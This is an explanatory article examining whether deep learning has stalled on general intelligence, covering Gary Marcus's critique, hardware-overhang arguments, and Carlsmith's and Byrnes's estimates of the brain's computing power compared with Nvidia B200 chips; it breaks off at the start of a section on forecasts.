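# Has deep learning stalled on general intelligence despite brain-scale hardware?

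## What is meant by saying that deep learning has stalled on general intelligence?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples, by adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It has dominated the field since about 2012 and is the basis of modern image recognition, game-playing programs and chatbots. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of unfamiliar tasks, as opposed to skill at tasks prepared for in advance. A machine with this ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

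Many researchers hold that deep learning has given systems a lot of skill at tasks they were prepared for, but little general intelligence. They find this odd because, by some estimates, computers are already as powerful as a human brain. People have made versions of this complaint since at least 2012, while the systems have changed enormously, so it helps to specify what has supposedly stalled.

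### Networks, chips and brains

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results with an offset, and passes the sum through a simple curve $f$: $y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offsets $b$, which are called the network's parameters. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

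Training usually begins with random parameters. The computer runs an example through the network and calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, makes the adjustments, and goes on to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word. When the trained model is run, the parameters stay fixed and the computer only calculates outputs for new inputs.

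A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. A single pass through a typical network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through one with a billion parameters takes roughly two billion FLOP. Training takes far more because it adds a backward pass and repeats both passes for every example.

Chips do this arithmetic with transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. Multiplying two numbers takes hundreds or thousands of them. Brains have neurons, cells that send pulses to one another, and synapses, the junctions where a pulse from one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, so people who compare brains with networks tend to compare synapses to parameters, though the match is loose.

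A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For example, one might contain ten thousand photographs, and a program's score would be the share it labels correctly.

### The argument in four steps

With those terms in hand, the case for a stall goes like this:

1. Computers now match the human brain in number of parts and in memory.
2. If hardware had been the obstacle, general ability should have followed once the hardware arrived.
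3. General ability has not followed.
4. So either an algorithmic idea is missing, or researchers are measuring the wrong things.

People dispute every step. Even if the first three are correct, they show only that something besides hardware was missing, which is less than step 4 claims. To conclude that the missing piece was an algorithm or a measure, one has to rule out other explanations, such as unsuitable training data or engineers not yet having spent enough time working with the machines. Step 1 also leaves unclear whether a computer must match the work a brain does in one second or over the decades in which a person learns, and matching the first does not mean matching the second.

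Step 4's mention of wrong measures is also ambiguous. Bad benchmarks might hide a general ability that the systems already have, in which case step 3 is false and deep learning has not stalled. Or they might draw researchers towards narrow skills, which would help explain why step 3 is true.

### From game players to language models

The argument that deep learning has stalled was most natural when laboratories trained each leading system for one game. Networks learned Pong and Breakout, and then, with help from tree search (a classical method of working through possible moves), chess and Go. These systems were narrow, meaning that each performed well on one task or family of tasks and could not carry that skill elsewhere. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a persistent critic of deep learning, wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that it "may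 well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. Also in 2018, the computer scientist Judea Pearl said that deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", a remark repeated in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*.

Language models made it harder to call deep learning narrow. A single model trained to predict text could also translate, summarise and answer questions, without separate training for each. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls along a power law as the model, the data set and the amount of computing grow, so that each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by about the same percentage. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025). If the trend held, size alone might bring generality.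 By mid-2022 DeepMind had presented Gato, one network for many different tasks, and a senior figure there had announced that "the game is over". Marcus replied in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* that Gato rarely did as well on a task as other systems of the day.

His best-known statement of the case, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), had come out that March in the magazine Nautilus. It makes three objections to the argument from scaling. The first is that scaling improves the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension. The second is that the scaling laws are observations and could stop holding, as Moore's law about chips arguably had. The third is that research on models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already shown scaling falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

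These claims rest on the diagnosis that networks interpolate well between examples they have seen but fail on cases far from them. A Tesla in self-driving mode did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. GPT-3, given a story about someone who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus's strongest evidence was the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest to play a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising the layout does not help. A program built purely on hand-written symbolic rules outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus proposed a hybrid that uses networks to recognise patterns and explicit symbols and rules to reason.

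Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not get to AGI. Despite the title, then, he was not predicting that all progress would end. His thesis is much more defensible than that prediction, but also harder to test.

Two years to the day after the essay's publication, he reviewed it claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). He granted "obvious and immense progress", with GPT-4 among his examples, but wrote "still true" beside most of the claims. He would have softened the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. His review is generous to the essay. Several of the claims could hardly have turned out false, such as that the field is full of hype, or that machines lack "genuine" comprehension, for which he offers no test. At least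 one of his verdicts looks wrong. He wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. His point about reliability does hold up, since the models of 2024 still invented facts.

The thesis has held up better than the examples used to support it. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning on its own struggled with arithmetic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every inference, and a specialist at MIT completed a series of independent technical checks within a week. The Clay Mathematics Institute,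 which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet recognised the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

Marcus can answer this kind of result by pointing out that Lean is symbol manipulation of exactly the sort he had asked for. Infobae's *La gran mentira de la IA* (2026) describes an interview in which he said that since late 2023 companies have wrapped their models in conventional programming while telling the public that they only make the models bigger. The column also cites an estimate by university researchers that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. That percentage does not show where the assistant's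 ability comes from, because the model's own skill is in its parameters, which are not written as lines of code. But if Marcus is even partly right, "deep learning alone has stalled" and "AI has stalled" have become separate claims, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

People now disagree about whether general ability has arrived. After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk said that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one user's reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training. Musk and LeCun are not really contradicting each other, because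 Musk is talking about what a system can do and LeCun about how much experience it needs to learn to do it. The researcher François Chollet has based a definition of intelligence on an idea close to LeCun's.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or effectively arrived, with the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. By that standard he rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there, general but uneven. His definition leaves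 out physical work, which is where LeCun's examples come from.

### Hardware ahead of algorithms

Those who accept step 3 and blame a missing idea often speak of a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already powerful enough for general intelligence but nobody knows the algorithm. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term somewhat more strongly, as a situation in which enough hardware exists to run *many* powerful systems by the time someone writes the software. With that much spare hardware, a great many copies of the first such system could run almost at once, whereas there will be few early systems if the software arrives while hardware is still expensive.

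Steven Byrnes estimated the cost of brain-scale computing in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He assumed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep networks, one that people could understand but have not yet found. If the brain runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, one of several estimates, thirty years (about $10^9$ seconds) comes to $10^{24}$ FLOP. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the price of that much computing at about $10 million in 2019, only ten times what DeepMind had spent on training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

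Cotra thought the low cost of such a training run counted against the idea, because many companies could have afforded one and none had produced a transformative system. Byrnes replied that nobody can use an algorithm that does not yet exist. Cotra infers from the lack of general intelligence despite brain-scale computing that brain-scale computing is probably not enough. Byrnes, given his assumptions, infers that the algorithm is missing. This is a problem for the four-step argument, because both replies fit the facts and the observation alone does not show which is right.

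Byrnes's post prompted a bolder one. lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that existing kinds of network, however large, would never beat the human brain in every domain outside robotics, because they learn too little from their data. In lsusr's view, the brain uses a radically different algorithm that would fit into a handful of scientific papers. lsusr predicted that people would have this algorithm running at scale on silicon within ten years of its becoming public, and that within another ten a start-up could afford to run it beyond the level of the smartest human. Readers objected that the title had the term backwards because the surplus was in hardware, and lsusr agreed. When asked about confidence in the predictions, lsusr answered "at least 10%".

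One commenter under *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* gave 95% to the prediction about inefficient learning but denied that there was an overhang, arguing that brains have far more connections than computers. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and a computer has about as many transistors, but each neuron has between $10^3$ and $10^5$ synapses, while a transistor connects to perhaps ten others (the commenter's guess). That gives the brain $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ connections, 100 to 10,000 times as many as the computer's $10^{12}$.

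The count is a fair reason for caution about step 1, because whether the brain and the computer look equal depends on which parts one counts. But it is a weak estimate. A computer stores a network's connections as numbers in memory, so it doesn't need a wire for each one. It uses the same transistors to process one connection after another, and switches them far faster than any neuron can fire. The count also errs in the other direction, because storing a single parameter takes many transistors.

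In *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, lsusr argued by elimination that theory is what's missing, after rejecting data, hardware, and the difficulty of writing the software. The elimination of hardware does not work. lsusr rejects it because more hardware would not bring *existing* algorithms to human level, but that could be true even if today's machines were also too weak for a better algorithm. A commenter made a different objection, that more hardware with the old algorithms and better algorithms on the old hardware might each be enough. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of the two is *the* missing thing.

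### If nobody can keep score

An essay from about the same time as Marcus's blames the difficulty of measuring progress. It was written by an engineer who was leaving machine learning after three years of work on automating it, and who observed that the field's interesting problems no longer come with a score between 0 and 1, as its older ones did. Translation and self-driving are hard or impossible to judge objectively enough to detect any but the largest improvements, so researchers struggle to tell which methods work. The engineer sketched a sceptical view in which the inability to score complex tasks must eventually lead to stagnation, "almost by definition", but also a far grander forecast in which engineers tend gigantic alien brains in thirty years' time, and was not sure that either was right.

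This engineer also expected most future advances to come from hardware, and thought the major modern techniques only slightly reworked ideas that were twenty to fifty years old. Both forum writers expected trouble for the field, but they disagreed almost completely about its source.

"Almost by definition" is too strong if it means only that nobody can see progress without a measure, since progress can happen unseen. The worry is more convincing as a point about how training works. Training lowers a number, so where nobody can write down a suitable number, the method has nothing to optimize. The record since then fits this reading fairly well. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), a Korea Times columnist observes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, fields with plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers, and expects much less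 where results are slow or messy, as in curing cancer. Chatbots are a partial exception, because from 2022 developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers, which turned a matter of taste into a rough score.

Mollick had the same difficulty when he tried Fable 5.2 on something messier than code. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects were coming up for bids, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to fill the first issues. He would have to wait a year to find out whether that was good work, and even then a single business could have succeeded or failed by luck.

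## Does today's hardware match the human brain?

A single AI chip matches the human brain in arithmetic per second, if a mid-range estimate for the brain is right, but it falls short in number of parts and in memory by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Large companies own enough chips to make up the difference. The argument for a stall starts from the claim that computers now match the brain in parts and memory, which holds for these large collections of chips but not for a single one. These comparisons are rough because nobody knows which of the brain's physical processes matter to thinking and which only keep the cells alive.

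For the report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. The minimum needed could be lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 will do, but a better design might use far fewer.

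### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, estimating how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's cells. His guiding idea is that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that sends the right signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

The basic event in such a model is one pulse, or spike, arriving at one synapse. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons have $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ in total. Carlsmith takes an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse:

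- Low end: $10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13}$ FLOP/s
- High end: $10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}$ FLOP/s

Many earlier writers assumed a much higher firing rate, often around 100 spikes a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 a second would use more than the whole body does. He estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average 0.16 spikes a second.

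The figure of one FLOP assumes the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can reproduce this with one addition. In a real neuron, the effect builds up and dies away over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to computing that curve. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

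A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so this cost might look negligible, but the computer may have to redo the calculation every millisecond and not only when a spike arrives. How much that costs depends on which model of a neuron is good enough. Carlsmith compares several, scaled up to the whole brain:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s for $10^{11}$ neurons |
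|---|---|
| A simple curve, as in an artificial network, every 10 milliseconds | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | $10^{15}$ |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track ions crossing the cell membrane | $10^{17}$ |
| A seven-layer network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | $10^{21}$ |
| A detailed physical simulation of a cortical neuron | perhaps $10^{24}$ |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are already more than is needed, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He therefore caps his range for firing at $10^{17}$, which is about the same as the upper end of his range for synapses.

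Learning adds to the total because synapses change strength with experience. Nobody knows what rule these changes follow. If the rule takes about as much computing as the method engineers use to train neural networks, learning roughly doubles the arithmetic, and many of the chemical changes are slow enough to need little computing. The brain also has other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells. Carlsmith's best guess is that these may matter to behaviour but are too slow or imprecise to add much to the total.

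### How the range could be wrong

The best evidence that $10^{17}$ is too low comes from the seven-layer network in the table. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The task required seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of one kind of receptor from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty seems to lie in what that receptor does in the neuron's branches. The seven-layer network takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, so $10^{11}$ of them would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

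This striking result does not show that each neuron does seven layers' worth of useful work. The researchers themselves thought that a smaller network might do as well. More importantly, predicting a system can take far more computation than the system itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, as the researchers proposed, would be a good test.

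Updating every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, also gives a higher number. At a thousand steps a second, that comes to $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second, each of which may take several FLOP. Some simulators work like this, though it seems wasteful when the average synapse receives at most one spike a second.

Even $10^{13}$ may be too high. Neurons are noisy, and groups of them often do much the same thing, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells that run on little energy, and could not redesign it from scratch. In the summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith finds these considerations more convincing than those for a higher range, although he notes that it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

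Neuroscience is too young to support a precise answer. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped their connections by 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Lack of computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and manipulate every transistor. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not recover how the chip processes information. Because those methods failed on a chip that engineers understand completely, it is hard to have much confidence in what they reveal about a cortex.

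### Three other routes

Carlsmith's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation that job needs to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that first processes an image. He assumed its job is to detect edges and motion, which he estimated would take $10^9$ calculations a second, and he scaled this up to $10^{14}$ for the whole brain. But the scaling factor could range from $10^3$ to $10^6$, depending on whether one compares the retina and brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second for the brain.

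His figure for the retina is probably too low, since the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the retina's output more fully take roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, which would give $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers because they depend heavily on how the researchers happened to build the networks, and because the retina is more specialised and less able to change than most of the brain.

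Another comparison is between the visual cortex and networks that recognise images. EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about $10^9$ FLOP per image. People can recognise around ten images a second, so matching them takes $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex does much more than label photographs, and these networks make mistakes that people don't. Any correction for these differences is guesswork. Eric Drexler compared the brain with networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

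The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information as $kT \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. Anders Sandberg's published figure is $1.6 \times 10^{22}$, apparently because he used a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one, but a factor of two hardly matters here. The brain probably operates far below this limit, because it spends much of its energy moving signals along fibres, which erases no bits. Carlsmith does not think the method is conclusive, but he doubts that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit.

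His communication method measures how fast signals move around the brain. Computer scientists rate some machines by how many links in a network they can follow each second, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts the brain at $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ TEPS. Eight supercomputers delivered about 1.9 billion TEPS for every $10^{12}$ FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's range would correspond to $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

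In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts recommends communication as a relatively independent check on estimates from computation. The check is less independent than it looks, because its TEPS range is exactly the product of two estimates AI Impacts gives elsewhere: 1.8 to $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 a second. The method therefore repeats Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses, but with about 500 FLOP for each instead of 1 to 100. The figure of 500 comes from the design of supercomputers, not from evidence about brains.

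### Carlsmith's verdict, and the cost of a copy

Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed. These estimates are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Even if his estimates are accepted, $10^{15}$ is best treated as the middle of a range that extends several orders of magnitude in each direction.

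People sometimes quote much larger figures from Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a brain into a computer. They estimated $10^{18}$ FLOP/s for a simulation of spiking neurons, $10^{22}$ for one that includes the electrical behaviour within each cell, and $10^{25}$ for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry. Participants in their workshop thought the right level of detail lay in this range. The roadmap's highest estimate, for simulating single molecules, was $10^{43}$.

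These numbers don't really conflict with Carlsmith's, which are for a machine that only has to do the same tasks as a brain and can use any method that works. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own way of working, and anyone unsure which details matter has to include them all. The figures are very rough even as estimates for emulation. Carlsmith points out that the list gives $10^{18}$ for spiking neurons, but the method used elsewhere in the list would give $10^{19}$.

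### Why a transistor is not a synapse

Claims that computers match the brain in number of parts usually count transistors, which are much simpler than synapses. A transistor by itself stores nothing once its control voltage is removed, and the fast memory inside a processor typically uses six transistors to hold one bit. A synapse combines memory, arithmetic and part of a learning mechanism. It holds its strength for as long as days or years, applies that strength to every spike that arrives, and changes it with experience.

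The speed of transistors more than makes up for this difference. A current AI chip does about $10^4$ FLOP per second for each of its transistors. By Carlsmith's figures, a synapse does the equivalent of between 0.1 and 100 FLOP per second. In arithmetic alone, one transistor therefore does as much as between 100 and 100,000 synapses.

Storage is harder to compare, because biologists disagree about how finely the brain can set the strength of a synapse. Tom Bartol and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses joining the same two cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes suggests how precisely the brain controls synapse size. They estimated at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths ($2^{4.7} \approx 26$).

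Other work that Carlsmith collects gives lower values. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence for 0.25 to 5 bits, and Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli (2013) wrote that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. If 4.7 bits is typical, $10^{14}$ synapses could hold about 60 terabytes, but this is a measure of capacity, not of how much a person has learned.

### One chip beside one brain

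Nvidia's B200 is an accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic that neural networks use. It has 208 billion transistors and 192 gigabytes of memory, and it can move about 8 terabytes a second between that memory and the processor. Its peak speed is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Newer chips improve on these figures, but by much less than the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's capacity.

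| Measure | Brain | One B200 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $10^{15}$ FLOP/s (range $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$) | $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 1 (up to 50) |
| Number of parts | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses | $2 \times 10^{11}$ transistors | 500 to 5,000 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ bytes | $2 \times 10^{11}$ bytes | 500 to 5,000 |
| Memory traffic, at one byte per spike at a synapse | $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ bytes/s | $8 \times 10^{12}$ bytes/s | 1 to 125 |

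Counting parts is the least meaningful way to compare hardware with the brain. Nvidia's figure of 208 billion transistors excludes the separate memory chips in the same package, which have one transistor per bit. Including them adds about 1.5 trillion transistors and lowers the number of Nvidia chips needed to match the brain to between 60 and 600. Because the result changes almost tenfold depending on whether memory is counted, it is a poor guide to intelligence.

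Memory is a more serious shortfall. Even at 4.7 bits per synapse instead of a full byte, storing the brain's synaptic strengths would still take 300 to 3,000 chips. A computer must also store which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes 37 bits, so if the wiring were completely irregular, the addresses would take up several times more room than the strengths. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. Artificial networks mostly avoid storing addresses by using regular wiring, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

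Memory traffic matters because a chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its processor. The B200 can do roughly 280 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so unless a program uses each byte many times, most of the arithmetic units sit idle. Companies that run chatbots avoid this by serving many users at once, so that each parameter they fetch is used for all of them. A machine that ran one mind at a time could not do this. The table's traffic figure is also optimistic, because it is based on fetching only the synapses that have just received a spike, and scattered fetches are slower than reading memory in order. If the machine had to read every synapse every millisecond, it would need 12,500 to 125,000 chips.

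The peak figure for arithmetic also needs caution, because the B200 reaches it only when multiplying large, full grids of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, because each neuron connects to only thousands of others out of a hundred billion, and only a small share of those connections carry a spike at any moment. A chip that treated all the missing connections as zeros would waste nearly all its arithmetic on them.

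So a data centre can match the brain, although a single chip has too little memory. Five hundred B200s could hold a byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses, with about a thousand times the computing power that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. The largest AI companies run sites with more than 100,000 accelerators. They already have brain-scale hardware, unless the high estimates of the brain's computing power are right or its wiring takes far more memory to represent than the strengths of its synapses.

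### The machine is bigger than the model

A machine of that size does not necessarily run a model of that size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026) reports a model with about 1.05 trillion parameters. The brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses, and at one byte each the parameters would fit on six B200s. Someone who believes that intelligence depends on the number of connections could therefore accept that brain-scale hardware exists but deny that anyone has built a brain-sized network.

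Whether that gap matters depends on whether a parameter does the same job as a synapse, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. One is that artificial networks reuse their parameters. An image network can learn to detect an edge once and apply the same few parameters across the whole picture. In the brain, each patch of visual cortex receives input from only its own part of the scene, so it probably has to learn to detect edges separately, with its own synapses. Language models also reuse parameters, applying the same set to every word in a passage.

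Steven Byrnes, whose cost estimate for brain-scale computing was described earlier, took this reasoning much further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He proposed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guessed that at least 10% of the cortex mainly holds information that language models also contain, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this would compress into about $10^{10}$ bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives $10^{11}$ bits. As a check, a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seemed to him rather a lot.

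The argument nearly assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that the language models of 2022 already held as much information about language as a person does. Byrnes also weakened the claim in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone could take 3 gigabytes or more, and Byrnes now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would still fit in the memory of one B200.

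Byrnes also conceded, perhaps more importantly, that a learner may need far more capacity than it takes to store what it ends up knowing. He imagines the cortex tracking a vast number of half-formed guesses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case one gathers enough evidence to be believed. Similarly, training a large neural network and then compressing what it has learned into a small one often works better than training the small one from the start. If the brain's extra synapses are there for learning, a mind might fit on one chip once trained, even if training it took hundreds.

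One synapse may also be equivalent to more than one parameter. In some theories of memory, each synapse has several internal quantities that change at different speeds, which keeps new learning from erasing old. Kording has suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of a neuron, and there are considerably more of these than synapses. Nobody has found how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, so we can infer little about a model's ability from a count that makes it "a hundred times smaller than a brain."

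### What chips and neurons each do cheaply

Most of these estimates are of how much computation a chip would need to imitate neurons. Byrnes thinks this is the wrong comparison, because neurons and chips are good at different elementary operations. Neurons can add up thousands of weak signals, but they are slow, so any method that needs many steps in a row takes them a long time. Chips carry out billions of steps a second and can look up a stored item by its address. A programmer could build whatever procedure lies behind human intelligence out of the operations chips can do, without imitating how the brain builds it out of neurons.

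He illustrates this with a pocket calculator. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a calculator that is multiplying them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work. In a December 2025 update, he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and a programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz computer. In the 1990s, ordinary 25-megahertz machines ran the same games well, with small flaws in the picture, because the software imitated what the console did without copying how its circuits did it.

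Byrnes suspects that parts of the brain exist mainly to work around the limits of neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has most of the brain's neurons, and he thinks it is there largely to compensate for slow nerve signals, so a chip would not need one.

He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate but uses $10^{14}$ synapses and one FLOP per spike, then divides by a further factor, perhaps as large as 100, which he admits he cannot justify. He arrives at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound". That is about the speed of an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had known how to build such a system for about three years.

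The calculator example shows that copying neurons may take far more computation than producing the same results directly. It does not show how much more, and differences in elementary operations could also favour the brain. Neurons store and process information in the same place, and they can leave most of their connections inactive with almost no extra arithmetic. Current chips do both badly. The factor of 100 is therefore the weakest part of Byrnes's estimate, although the estimate would still fall within Carlsmith's range without it.

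Byrnes lists several ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. His reasoning about memory might be confused, in which case the machine would need 10 to 100 terabytes, or about 50 to 500 B200s. The possibility he considers most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computing and will make up for it with scale, so that they might need a thousand graphics cards to run a system that a better program could run on one.

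## Does brain-scale computing power predict general intelligence?

Estimates of the brain's computing power have been fairly good for predicting when fast hardware would arrive, but poor for predicting what people could do with it. The large AI companies can now match the amount of computation a brain does, even over a lifetime, but we can't infer from this how intelligent their machines should be. The forecasters who tried to do so got some things impressively right, though often not the things their arguments depended on.

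### Two forecasts from hardware

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, the roboticist who later estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of images. His laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for them, and he concluded that AI needed much faster computers. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing machines, which carried out about a million instructions a second, were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. People have therefore been claiming a hardware overhang for roughly fifty years.

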